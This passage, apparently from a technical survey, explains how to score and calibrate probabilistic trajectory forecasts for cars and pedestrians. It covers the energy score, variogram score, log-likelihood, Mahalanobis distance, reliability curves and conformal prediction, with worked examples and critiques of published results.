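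For the energy score to be strictly proper, the average distance between samples has to be finite, as it is for cars and pedestrians. Some versions also raise every distance to a power $\beta$. *ESP* (2026), which uses the score to train a generator whose density can't be computed, requires $\beta$ to be strictly between 0 and 2. At $\beta = 2$ the spread cancels out, leaving the squared error of the mean path, which is proper but not strictly proper.

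### Estimating it from K samples

The first term is easy to estimate from $K$ samples, by averaging their distances from the outcome. The second term requires the average distance between two independent samples, and here many implementations make a small mistake. They add up the distances over all $K^2$ ordered pairs and divide by $K^2$. But $K$ of those pairs consist of a sample and itself, at distance zero, so the result is too small by a factor of $(K-1)/K$. Zhou and colleagues show that the estimate without this bias is

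$$\widehat{\text{ES}}=\frac1K\sum_k\lVert x_k-y\rVert-\frac{1}{2K(K-1)}\sum_{k\ne l}\lVert x_k-x_l\rVert .$$

Dividing by $K^2$ gives a forecaster too little credit for spread, so it pays to report too little spread. The effect on the best report depends on $K$:

| K | Best share on the main branch (truth 70%) | Best Gaussian spread (truth 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.38 |
| 6 | 74% | 0.73 |
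| 20 | 71% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.98 |

The biased version is common. Shahroudi and colleagues use it, and *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), a review that recommends the energy score for forecasts made of many paths, gives the biased formula. NVIDIA's *earth2studio.statistics.energy_score*, a function for weather forecasts, also uses it unless the user turns on the "fair" option.

Dividing by $K^2$ is right in one situation, when the $K$ paths are the whole forecast and not a random sample from it. A list of paths with confidences $p_k$ is such a forecast, and its exact energy score is

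$$\sum_k p_k\lVert x_k-y\rVert-\tfrac12\sum_{k,l}p_kp_l\lVert x_k-x_l\rVert .$$

An evaluator could apply the energy score to the six-path submissions of the driving benchmarks without asking entrants for anything new. It would also remove the incentive to drop a rare branch. Suppose three branches have ends that are all 8 m apart and are taken with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Forecasting those probabilities gives an expected score of 2.16 m, while giving the rare branch zero probability gives a worse score of 2.22 m.

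The number of pairs grows with the square of $K$, so the energy score takes much longer to compute with large samples. Zhou and colleagues timed the energy score and the best-of-K error on paths of 1,200 steps. With 20 samples, the energy score took 0.13 milliseconds and the best-of-K error took 0.03. With 2,000 samples, they took 824 and 10 milliseconds. The computing time hardly matters at the sample sizes usual in trajectory forecasting.

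WeatherBench2, a benchmark for weather models, compares the two terms directly by dividing the average distance between samples by the average distance to the outcome. The ratio is 1 for an honest forecaster and 0 for one that returns a single path. According to its documentation, a wrong forecast can also have a ratio of 1. In the fork example, the even sampler's two averages are both 4 m, so its ratio is the same as the honest sampler's, though their energy scores differ.

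### One score for a whole path

A path is a series of positions, so an evaluator has to decide what "distance" means between two paths. Shahroudi and Kull (2023), in *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, set out several versions:

| Version | What it compares | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path | All coordinates at all steps, as one long vector | Nothing in principle |
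| Averaged over time steps | Positions at each step separately | How a position at one step goes with the next |
| Averaged over coordinates | The full sequence of $x$, then the full sequence of $y$ | How $x$ and $y$ go together |
| Last step | Final positions | Everything before the end |

For a forecaster that returns one path, the energy score averaged over time steps is the ADE, and the energy score at the last step is the FDE. The whole-path version is then the square root of the summed squared distances, so it grows with the number of steps unless the evaluator divides by the square root of that number. The version averaged over coordinates has an additional weakness for road data, because rotating the map changes the score.

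Suppose a pavement has two sides, 1 m apart. Half of all walkers keep to the left for two steps and half keep to the right. Three forecasters all say, correctly, that a walker is equally likely to be on either side at each step. The first knows that walkers keep to their side. The second picks a side afresh at each step, and the third has every walker cross over:

| Forecaster | Averaged over time steps | Whole path |
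|---|---|---|
| Walkers keep to their side | 0.25 | **0.35** |
| Side chosen afresh at each step | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Walkers always cross | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Scoring the whole path can separate forecasts that tie when scores are averaged over time steps or coordinates. Shahroudi and colleagues give a pair of toy forecasts that both score 0.250 when averaged over time steps but 0.297 and 0.703 on the whole path. A second pair ties at 0.265 when averaged over coordinates but scores 0.302 and 0.590 on the whole path.

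At the fork, every version ranks the four forecasters in the same order, because a car's branch determines its entire path.

### Tests with a known truth

Shahroudi and Kull tested the score on simulated paths, where the correct forecast is known. An object moves along a line in three steps, each drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. They generated 1,000 outcomes and gave each forecaster up to 500 samples per outcome. One series of forecasters had the mean of the steps slightly wrong, and another had the standard deviation wrong by up to about a quarter.

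When only the mean was wrong, every metric except the single-best-sample errors was lowest for the correct forecaster. When the spread was wrong, ADE and FDE were lowest for a forecaster with too little spread. All versions of the energy score were lowest at or very near the truth.

Shahroudi and colleagues repeated the test with 5,000 outcomes and between 10 and 300 samples, comparing minFDE, averaged FDE and the last-step energy score. Only the energy score identified the correct forecaster. They list its behaviour with few samples as an open question. Shahroudi and Kull also found that it identified the correct forecaster more reliably with more samples. The division by $K^2$ probably explains much of this. With 10 samples, it moves the best standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.165.

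One table in the 2023 paper needs care. It compares the correct forecaster with one whose steps have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 50 samples, the results after three steps are:

| Metric | Correct forecaster | Too little spread |
|---|---|---|
| Best single sample, FDE | **0.020** | 0.029 |
| "Top 10%" FDE | 0.406 | **0.363** |
| Last-step energy score | **0.107** | 0.110 |

A top-10% error is the average error of the closest tenth of the samples. In this table it is lower for the overconfident forecaster by a wide margin, but the row seems to be mislabelled. Shahroudi and Kull's plots put the top-10% FDE between 0.04 and 0.055, nearly ten times lower than the table does. The Gaussian formula for the error averaged over all samples gives 0.39 for the correct forecaster and 0.35 for the overconfident one. These are close to the values in the table, so the row probably contains the ordinary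 averaged FDE. A true top-10% error behaves more like minFDE. It should be roughly 0.045 for the correct forecaster and 0.055 for the overconfident one, and a forecaster with somewhat too much spread would score better than either.

On real pedestrians the truth is unknown, but Shahroudi and colleagues could still check whether the energy score changes the ranking. They took three published models trained on ETH/UCY and drew samples in three ways: at random, quasi-randomly (which spaces the draws more evenly), and with an extra network that learns which samples to use. The averages over the five scenes are:

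| Model | Random: minADE / ES | Quasi-random: minADE / ES | Learned: minADE / ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.96 |
| PECNet | 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.87 |
| SGCN | 0.35 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.21 / 0.76 |

Switching from quasi-random to learned sampling cut SGCN's minADE by more than a quarter but left its energy score unchanged. For STGCNN, minADE fell just as much and the energy score got worse. The learned samples were better placed to reduce the best-of-K error, but they didn't describe where people go any better. On three of the five scenes, SGCN had a better energy score with quasi-random samples than with learned ones. Those gaps were only 0.01 to 0.03, so the evidence for ranking quasi-random sampling above learned sampling is weaker than the evidence that the large minADE gain comes mostly from where the samples are placed.

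### How strongly the score reacts

A strictly proper score gives the true distribution the best expected score, but it doesn't guarantee a large margin over wrong forecasts. The main criticism of the energy score is that it hardly changes when a forecast gets the dependence between quantities wrong. For example, a trajectory forecast might treat the error at each second as unrelated to the error at the previous second.

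Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, worked out the worst case for Gaussian distributions, in which two quantities always take the same value and a forecaster gets the mean and spread of each right but treats them as independent. The forecaster's expected energy score is only 7.4% worse than a perfect forecast's. With more quantities the penalty rises but stays below 15%. For a less extreme error, such as a forecast correlation of 0.4 when the true one is 0.8, the score is less than 2% worse.

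The limit holds only for Gaussians. On the two-sided pavement, a forecast that chooses a side afresh at each step also treats perfectly linked positions as independent, which makes the whole-path score 21% worse. So the criticism applies more to smooth uncertainty about speed or heading than to a choice between separate routes.

Pinson and Tastu also found that the energy score is about 50 times more sensitive to errors in the mean than in the variance. That ratio compares the ranges of two plots, one of which includes forecasts 15 standard deviations off centre, so it is a poor guide to the score's sensitivity to realistic errors.

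A small percentage difference in score between two forecasters can be easy to detect if it varies little from case to case. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare forecasters, takes the difference in score for each case and uses the variation in these differences to judge whether their average could be due to chance. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, combined this test with the energy score in several simulation studies. The energy score was the only score they examined that clearly separated the true model from all the alternatives, and they concluded that Pinson and Tastu's verdict was wrong.

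By the same calculation, an evaluator using the energy score would need about 60 cars at the fork to show that the honest sampler is better than the main-branch forecaster, and about 130 to show that it is better than the even sampler. These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

In Shahroudi and Kull's simulation, overconfidence was easier to detect than excess spread. The last-step energy score distinguished the forecaster with 25% too little spread from the correct one with a p-value of 0.1%, so chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. For a forecaster with 25% too much spread, the p-value was 30%.

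Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, made the most systematic study of this question. They built 19 kinds of forecasting error and set the size of each so that the negative log-likelihood, the benchmark score in their study, would detect it 80% of the time from 30 cases. They then measured how often other proper scores detected the same errors. These are four of their results, averaged over problems of different sizes:

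| Error in the forecast | CRPS, averaged over variables | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 77% | **83%** | 10% |
| All spreads too small | 45% | 61% | **78%** |
| Correlations missing | 8% | **25%** | 24% |
| One of several peaks missing | 9% | **10%** | 8% |

The detection rates in the bottom two rows are discouraging, since chance alone would give 5%. But the errors are small by design, and 30 cases is a small sample. A test that detects an error 25% of the time with 30 cases would need about 200 cases to detect it 80% of the time. One that starts at 10% would need about 1,400. Most trajectory benchmarks have that many, although cases cut from the same person's walk overlap, so each adds less information. The missing peak at the fork is a much bigger error than those in the table, which is why 60 cars are enough to detect it.

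The number of samples also matters. With fewer samples than forecast quantities, the energy score detected an error in one mean less than 20% of the time. The usual 20 samples are slightly fewer than the 24 quantities in a pedestrian forecast and far fewer than the 160 in an 8-second Waymo forecast.

### The variogram score

The variogram score was proposed by Scheuerer and Hamill in 2015 to measure dependence more directly. It looks at how far apart the values at two time steps are, and compares the forecast's typical gap with the actual one:

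$$\text{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{k,l}w_{kl}\Big(|y_k-y_l|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_k-X_l|^p\Big)^2,$$

where $w_{kl}$ are weights that the evaluator chooses and $p$ is usually 0.5. On the two-sided pavement, real walkers never change sides, so the actual gap between the two steps is always zero. The first forecaster gets this right and scores zero. The second predicts an average gap of 0.5 and the third a gap of 1, so the score separates all three much more sharply than the energy score does.

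But it depends only on the gaps. If a forecast puts every position 3 m too far along the $x$-axis, the gaps and the score stay the same. This is why it detected only 10% of the errors in Marcotte and colleagues' first row. It is proper but not strictly proper, so it can supplement the energy score but not replace it.

The two scores together can still miss a fault. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simulator of car-following to 109 recorded drives by 11 drivers, using four fitting methods, and scored the results on drives they had held back. Both scores ranked the methods in the same order, with fitting by the energy score first. But real drivers' deviations from the model lasted much longer than the simulated ones. The correlation between deviations five seconds apart was 0.57 in the recordings and 0.22 in the model. The best method's 90% bands contained the actual path 42% of the time. Because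 all four methods used the same simulator, comparing their scores couldn't reveal whether any of them was good.

### Negative log-likelihood

If a forecaster's probability density $f$ can be computed at any point, its forecast can be scored by the negative log-likelihood, $-\log f(y)$, which is low when the forecast gave a high density to the actual outcome $y$. This score is also strictly proper. It depends only on the density at $y$, so it ignores how far the rest of the forecast's probability lies from $y$.

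For a Gaussian on a plane with standard deviation $s$ in each direction, and an outcome at distance $r$ from the centre, it is

$$-\log f(y)=\log(2\pi s^2)+\frac{r^2}{2s^2}.$$

The first part penalizes spread, and the second penalizes misses, more heavily when the predicted spread is small. Switching from metres to centimetres adds about 9.2 to the score for every predicted position, so only score differences between forecasters using the same unit are meaningful.

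Marcotte and colleagues chose the likelihood as their benchmark because a classical result by Neyman and Pearson makes it the best possible way to tell two distributions apart. Zhou and colleagues saw this advantage when they estimated the noise in their simulated driver, whose true value was 0.47. The exact likelihood gave a median estimate of 0.468, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.025. The energy score gave a median of 0.382, and the middle half spanned 0.221, though the median rose to 0.453 with 12 observed paths instead of one. The comparison favors the likelihood, because that method was given the correct values of all the other parameters and data without measurement error.

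Both scores prefer the truth, but they disagree about which errors are worse. For a Gaussian on a plane, the expected penalties for a wrong spread are:

| Stated spread relative to the truth | Energy score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single point) | +41% | infinite |
| 0.5 | +8% | +1.61 |
| 0.75 | +1.8% | +0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +5% | +0.26 |
| 2 | +16% | +0.64 |

A forecaster that doubles the true spread does worse than one that halves it under the energy score, but much better under the likelihood. Real forecasters are never exactly right, so the choice between two strictly proper scores can decide which forecaster ranks higher.

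At the fork, all the probability sits on two points, so the density is infinite. The equivalent score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the branch the car took. The honest and even samplers average 0.61 and 0.69, as they did under p-minFDE. The main-branch forecaster's score is infinite because it gave no probability to a branch that 30% of cars take. The mean path's score is also infinite.

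A milder version of this happens on real data, where a single case can decide a comparison. Suppose 1,000 cars scatter around their forecast positions with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. One forecaster predicts that standard deviation, and another predicts 0.625 m. The first has the lower negative log-likelihood, by 0.086 per car on average, or about 86 in total. If one car instead ends up 12 m from its forecast position, it adds 288 to the first forecaster's total and 184 to the second's, so the second moves ahead. The same car changes the difference between their average energy scores by about a tenth of a millimetre, and the first forecaster stays ahead.

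It is debatable whether this is a flaw. If the car really braked hard, the likelihood correctly penalizes both forecasters for giving hard braking almost no probability, which a safety engineer would want to know. If the tracker confused two cars, the ranking depends on a recording error. Capping the penalty would hide the problem, but a capped logarithm, like the one in p-minFDE, is not proper. A forecaster can instead limit the penalty by spreading a little of its probability over a wide area, which leaves the scoring rule unchanged.

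### Likelihood without a density

Many forecasters only produce samples, so they provide no density for computing log loss. Kay and colleagues chose the energy score for their animal-movement benchmark partly because they couldn't use log loss to compare all the kinds of model they wanted to include.

The usual workaround is kernel density estimation. The evaluator centers a Gaussian on each sample and averages the Gaussians into a density. The evaluator also chooses their width, called the bandwidth, which affects the result. If the bandwidth is too small, an outcome that falls between two samples gets almost no density. If it is too large, every forecast looks more spread out than it was.

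The bandwidth can reverse a ranking. Suppose positions scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction. A calibrated forecaster samples with that spread, and an overconfident one samples with 0.5 m. With many samples, a bandwidth of $h$ turns a spread of $s$ into $\sqrt{s^2+h^2}$. At a bandwidth of 0.1 m, the calibrated forecaster's expected log-likelihood is higher by 1.5 nats. At 0.87 m, the overconfident forecaster's spread becomes about 1 m, matching the true spread, while the calibrated one's becomes 1.32 m. The overconfident forecaster then scores higher by 0.13 nats. Using the same bandwidth for every forecaster therefore doesn't prevent the reversal.

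Dependence between time steps is also hard to score. A 12-step path has 24 dimensions, too many to estimate its density from any realistic number of samples. Evaluators can instead estimate a separate density at each step and average the results, but this ignores dependence between steps, as does averaging the energy score over time steps.

### Mahalanobis distance

*Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* names the negative log-likelihood and the average Mahalanobis distance among the alternatives to displacement errors. Mohamed and colleagues (2022) proposed the average Mahalanobis distance in *Social-Implicit*, arguing that motion planning and collision avoidance need a complete view of the predictions.

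A Mahalanobis distance is a distance measured in standard deviations. If the samples at some step have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes their spread in each direction, then

$$D=\sqrt{(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)}.$$

A pedestrian who ends up 1 m from the centre of a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 m is 2 standard deviations away. Mohamed and colleagues average this distance over time steps. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, so that a forecast with two branches isn't reduced to one ellipse centred between them.

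The average Mahalanobis distance uses all the samples, but a forecaster can lower it by being vague. For a calibrated Gaussian forecast in two dimensions, it is 1.25. Doubling the forecast's standard deviation halves it to 0.63, and spreading the forecast over a whole city brings it close to zero. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also report the average maximum eigenvalue, which is the variance of the samples in the direction where they spread most. A good forecaster should score low on both.

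That leaves the evaluator to decide how much extra spread a smaller distance is worth. For a single Gaussian, the negative log-likelihood already settles the exchange rate:

$$-\log f(y)=\tfrac12D^2+\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\log 2\pi.$$

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the second grows with the area the forecast covers. Inflating the spread lowers the first term and raises the second, and their sum is lowest on average when the forecast spread matches the true spread.

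## Checking whether the stated uncertainty is right

Suppose two forecasters predict the same mean path for every car, so their ADE and FDE are identical. At the last step, each car's actual position follows a two-dimensional Gaussian centered on its predicted position. One forecaster gives the correct standard deviation, and the other gives half of it. The 90% region from each forecast should contain the car 90% of the time. The first forecaster's regions do, but the second's contain the car only 44% of the time. If a forecaster gives twice the correct standard deviation, its 90% regions contain the car more than 99.9% of the time.

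The energy score and the likelihood both rank the correct forecaster first, but a worse score doesn't show whether a forecaster's stated uncertainty is too small or too large. In this example, stating either half or 1.66 times the true standard deviation makes the expected energy score 8% worse. The 90% regions contain the car 44% of the time in the first case and 99.8% of the time in the second, so the first forecaster should widen its distribution and the second should narrow it. The metric-specific policies of Knoche and colleagues have the same limit, since a misfit distribution only produces a worse score. To find the direction of the error, an evaluator has to compare the stated probabilities with what happened.

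### Regions, coverage and the reliability curve

The comparison starts from nested prediction regions, one for each probability level. For a two-dimensional Gaussian the regions are ellipses, and an outcome at Mahalanobis distance $D$ lies on the edge of the region with level $1-e^{-D^2/2}$. The 90% region therefore extends to 2.15 standard deviations, and regions of one, two and three standard deviations contain 39%, 86% and 99% of outcomes. The familiar 68%, 95% and 99.7% apply only in one dimension, and an evaluator who expects them in two will wrongly judge a calibrated forecast overconfident.

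Forecasts with several peaks need regions of other shapes, such as one patch on each branch of a fork. The usual choice is the smallest region that holds the required probability, which consists of the places with the highest density. The evaluator can locate the actual position relative to these regions without constructing them, by sampling 1,000 positions from the forecast and computing the forecast density at each of them and at the actual position. If 620 of the samples have a higher density than the actual position, the actual position lies on the edge of the 62% region. If a forecaster returns only samples, the evaluator must estimate the density first, and the choice of bandwidth affects the result.

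Counting how often the outcome falls inside the region at each level gives the coverage. Plotting coverage against the stated level gives the reliability curve, which follows the diagonal for a calibrated forecaster, runs below it for an overconfident one and above it for one that is too vague. In the Gaussian example, if the stated standard deviation is $r$ times the true one, a region with level $c$ contains the outcome with probability $1-(1-c)^{r^2}$:

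| Stated level | Half the true spread | Correct spread | Twice the true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 44% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 99% | 68% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average absolute gap between stated level and coverage. If the levels are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the ECE in this example is $\left|\frac{1}{1+r^2}-\frac12\right|$. This is 0.30 whether the stated spread is half or twice the true spread, so the ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports signed gaps instead. It subtracts 39%, 86% and 99% from the measured coverage of the regions within one, two and three standard deviations, so a negative number means overconfidence.

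### Ranks for samples, confidences for lists of paths

Samples can be used to check the stated uncertainty without a density. With 20 samples, the evaluator adds the actual path as a 21st and ranks all 21 by distance from their common centre. If the forecast is right, the actual path is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks and is the farthest out in about 5% of cases. It is the farthest out in roughly 40% of cases for the half-spread forecaster and almost never for the double-spread forecaster.

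The same method works for any number that describes a path, such as the distance travelled. The evaluator sorts the 21 values and plots how often the actual path has each rank. A pile-up at both ends means too little spread, a hump in the middle means too much, and a slope means that the forecasts are biased in one direction. Which errors the check can find depends on the number chosen. On the two-sided pavement, a forecaster that picks a side independently at each step has perfect ranks for the position at every step. Ranking by the number of times a walker changes sides exposes the mistake, because real walkers never change sides.

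For a short list of paths with confidences, the evaluator groups the paths by confidence and counts how often a path in each group was the closest of its list. Paths with a confidence of 0.3 should be the closest 30% of the time. This check is weaker than it looks. These are the results at the fork if each forecaster submits its paths once:

| Forecaster | Stated confidence | Share that were closest | Share within 2 m |
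|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampler | 0.7 and 0.3 | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% |
| Mean path | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Main branch only | 1 | 100% | 70% |
| Even sampler | 0.5 for both | 50% | 50% |

All four forecasters pass the closest-path check. A forecaster that gives only one path always passes, because that path is the closest one however far it is from the truth. If the check requires a path to end within 2 m of the truth, the mean-path and main-branch forecasters fail. The even sampler still passes, because it gives each of its two paths a confidence of 0.5 and one of them is right every time. Its error appears only when the branches are counted separately, since one is right in 70% of cases and the other in 30%.

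Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, changed how their network learns its confidences and measured their calibration on the Argoverse data. On the first Argoverse dataset, the ECE fell from 0.05 to 0.00, but the confidence-weighted ADE rose from 1.88 to 1.94 m, while the minADE barely changed. On Argoverse 2, the weighted ADE also rose, from 2.87 to 2.98 m. Putting all the confidence on the most likely path lowers the weighted ADE, so better calibration should raise it slightly. A team that chose its model by weighted ADE would have kept the worse-calibrated version.

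### Errors that cancel and samples that are too small

Coverage can be right over a whole dataset but wrong for every group within it. Suppose a forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 m for every car, but the true value is 0.5 m for the 80% of cars that go straight and 1.8 m for the 20% that turn. The 90% regions then contain 99.99% of the straight cars and 51% of the turning ones, or 90% overall. The 50% regions contain 79% of all cars, so the full reliability curve does reveal a problem, but it makes the forecaster look too cautious. In fact, the forecaster is badly overconfident about the turning cars, which matter most to a driver waiting at the junction.

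Evaluators should repeat the check separately for straight paths, turns and rare manoeuvres, and for each time step. If a forecaster's spread grows too slowly, its regions can be too wide after one second and too narrow after five, yet look fine when all time steps are combined.

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases in each part. For $n$ independent cases, the standard error of a coverage figure $c$ is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$. At 90% coverage, the standard error is about one percentage point for 1,000 cases and three points for 100, so measuring 87% on 100 turns is no evidence of overconfidence.

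The formula understates the standard error when cases come from the same recording, because they aren't independent. Ullah and Baca tested their drone forecaster on 13,500 cases, which would give a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point. But they cut them from only about 17 recordings by moving a seven-second window forward a tenth of a second at a time, so neighbouring cases share almost all their data. If all the windows in a recording gave the same result, the standard error would be about seven points. A safer estimate comes from repeatedly sampling whole recordings at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the coverage varies between samples.

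### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be calibrated without using any information about the individual car. Suppose one forecaster uses a car's speed and heading to predict its position with a standard deviation of 1 m. Another ignores the car and reports how all cars in the dataset scatter, with a standard deviation of 5 m. Both have perfect reliability curves, but the first forecaster's 90% region is a circle with a radius of 2.1 m, while the second's has a radius of 10.7 m. The larger circle covers 25 times the area and may include the whole junction.

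Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic Forecasts, Calibration and Sharpness*, set the goal as the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. In practice, this means reporting the size of the prediction regions next to their coverage. The energy score and the likelihood reward both calibration and sharpness, so unlike a calibration error, they can rank forecasters.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* shows on data from real cars that a low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful uncertainty estimates. Of the three models with a reported calibration error, the diffusion model cVMDx had the lowest, 0.10, against 0.12 for the combination of five networks and 0.17 for the single network with random changes. But its ADE was 1.34 m, three times that of the five networks, and its average variance was 4.04 m² against their 0.75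 m². Its stated uncertainty also barely rose with its actual error (a correlation of 0.05, against about 0.33 for the other two), so a planner couldn't use it to decide which forecasts to trust.

cVMDx also had by far the worst negative log-likelihood, 11.32 against about 0.5. With an average variance of 4.04 m², the spread can account for at most 2.5 of that. The rest implies that the squared Mahalanobis distance averaged at least 17, when a calibrated Gaussian forecast would average 2. Some cars must have ended up very far outside their regions. The ECE can't register this, because it stops at the 95% level and counts a car just outside the region the same as one ten times as far away.

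### Accuracy and calibration side by side

Ivanovic and colleagues found that two pedestrian models with almost the same accuracy on ETH/UCY can misstate their uncertainty in opposite directions. Trajectron++ was trained mainly for likelihood, and the other model was trained only to match the uncertainty of the tracking system that supplies past positions. Their FDEs at 3.6 seconds were 0.72 and 0.73 m. The two-standard-deviation region should contain 86% of pedestrians, but it contained about 32% for Trajectron++ and 99% for the other model. Trajectron++ had the better likelihood despite its poor coverage. It forecasts a mixture of many narrow Gaussians, and the way the coverage count treats that mixture may partly explain the low figure.

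In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) isolated the effect of training by training the same Social LSTM network on pedestrian data in three ways. The first used likelihood alone, and the second added a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance. The third used a loss they designed to push the Mahalanobis distances towards the distribution they would have if the Gaussian forecasts were right, with an added term for the error of the mean. They also retrained other networks, including DSTIGCN, with this loss. The table shows some of their results beside those from the highway and drone data. The calibration errors use a different set of levels for each dataset, so only figures for the same data are comparable.

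| Data | Model | ADE | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara pedestrians | Social LSTM, likelihood | 0.42 m | 0.177 |
| | Social LSTM, likelihood and distance penalty | 0.42 m | 0.364 |
| | Social LSTM, matched distances | 0.42 m | **0.046** |
| ETH pedestrians | DSTIGCN, likelihood | **1.14 m** | 0.157 |
| | DSTIGCN, matched distances | 3.25 m | **0.060** |
| Highway cars | Five networks | **0.44 m** | 0.12 |
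| | One network with random changes | 0.54 m | 0.17 |
| | cVMDx | 1.34 m | **0.10** |
| Drones | AeroCast | **0.055 m** | 0.647 |
| | MLP-MDN | 0.125 m | **0.645** |

In the Zara scenes, the two versions of the network have the same ADE to the centimetre, but their calibration errors differ by a factor of eight. A forecaster can always lower its Mahalanobis distance by widening its predicted distribution, and the version with the distance penalty did this. Its one-standard-deviation regions contained 91% of pedestrians instead of 39%. The likelihood-trained version had a less obvious problem. Its regions contained too many pedestrians at one standard deviation (67%) and too few at three (about 94% instead of 99%), as happens when most people walk almost exactly straight on and a few turn off. Scaling all the regions by the same factor can't fix both errors.

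Across four networks and four datasets, the matched-distance loss lowered the calibration error in 15 of 16 comparisons with likelihood training, but made the ADE worse in nine of those. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues then gave the forecasts to a planner that steered a simulated robot through the recorded crowds. The robot reached its goal more often with the matched-distance forecasts in ten comparisons and less often in five. In the most striking case, DSTIGCN on ETH, the ADE nearly tripled while the success rate rose from 80% to 91%, or about five more successes in 44 runs. The robot also took twice as long to arrive. Some of the gain probably comes from wide regions making the planner more cautious, whether or not they are well calibrated.

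Overconfidence more likely comes from overfitting than from likelihood training itself. Networks fit the paths they trained on more closely than new ones, and learn a spread that matches the training errors. Ivanovic and colleagues blame likelihood training because the likelihood is highest when the forecast shrinks to a point on the true position, but that is true only for a single path whose outcome the forecaster already knows. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that likelihood training can produce too little spread or too much, because one part of the formula favours a small spread and the other a large one, and a network may fail to balance them. However, the likelihood is strictly proper, so on average the two parts balance at the true spread.

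The calibration error of 0.65 that Ullah and Baca report for drones is hard to reconcile with the method they describe. Their formula averages over regions from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations wide, and even regions that always contained the drone would score only about 0.24. A value of 0.65 must therefore mean extreme overconfidence, with the regions containing the drone about 11% of the time on average instead of the expected 76%. But they also prevent the network from stating a standard deviation below 5 cm for a step of a tenth of a second, in which these drones typically move only 7 cm. Even a forecast of no movement would then usually be within two standard deviations of the drone's actual position. They probably computed either the calibration error or the standard deviation differently from how they describe it, so the near tie in calibration error is weak evidence about the models.

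### Conformal prediction

An evaluator who finds poor coverage can correct it afterwards. Conformal prediction widens or narrows the regions until they hold on data that the model didn't train on. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, sets out the standard version for one time step:

1. Collect $n$ recorded cases that played no part in training, and measure the forecast's error in each.
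2. Sort the errors and take the one in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses. With 99 cases and 10% misses, this is the 90th smallest.
3. Draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast.

If the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires no assumptions about the forecaster or about how people or cars move.

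The highway paper applied this method at the 95% level with 685 held-out cases, using the Mahalanobis distance as the error so that the regions keep the shape of the model's own ellipses. Coverage on the test data rose from 62.0% to 95.4% for the five networks and from 67.5% to 95.7% for the single network, and the average region became 34% and 17% wider, respectively. The ECE improved only from 0.12 to 0.11 and from 0.17 to 0.11, because a factor chosen for the 95% level may not suit other levels. The size of the correction is uncertain, though, because the paper describes a reliability plot in which both models run above the diagonal at most levels and approach it near the top, whereas 62% coverage at the 95% level would be far below the diagonal.

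The guarantee is an average over all cases. The forecaster with one standard deviation for both straight and turning cars already has 90% coverage overall, so the method would leave its 90% regions unchanged, and coverage for turning cars would stay at 51%. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calibrating separately for each kind of driving scenario, and separately along and across the road. Each group then has fewer calibration cases, so coverage varies more. The true coverage of nominal 90% regions varies by about six percentage points between calibration sets of 20 cases, compared with about one point between sets of 1,000.

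Shu and colleagues measure the error from whichever predicted path came closest, so their intervals don't apply to a path chosen in advance. A planner can't know beforehand which path will be closest, so it would have to draw the interval around all of them. Even then, the vehicle may not be within both the along-road and across-road limits of any single path, because the closest path along the road may not be the closest across it.

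The standard version also covers only one time step. To cover a whole path, *Safe-Ballbot* divides the permitted share of misses among the steps. For a 12-step pedestrian forecast with 90% coverage overall, each step needs 99.2% coverage, which takes at least 119 calibration cases. If the errors are Gaussian, the radius of each step's region grows by 44% and its area doubles. These regions are usually larger than necessary, because a forecast that misses at one step tends to miss at the next. Shu and colleagues make them smaller by modelling how the errors at different steps are related.

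*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) gives each calibration trajectory a single score to get regions that hold for all the chosen objects and times at once. A missing prediction counts as an infinite error, so the region becomes the whole plane when the forecaster fails. According to the paper, the guarantee doesn't cover moments between the chosen times, a particular scene, or whether the robot can react in time.

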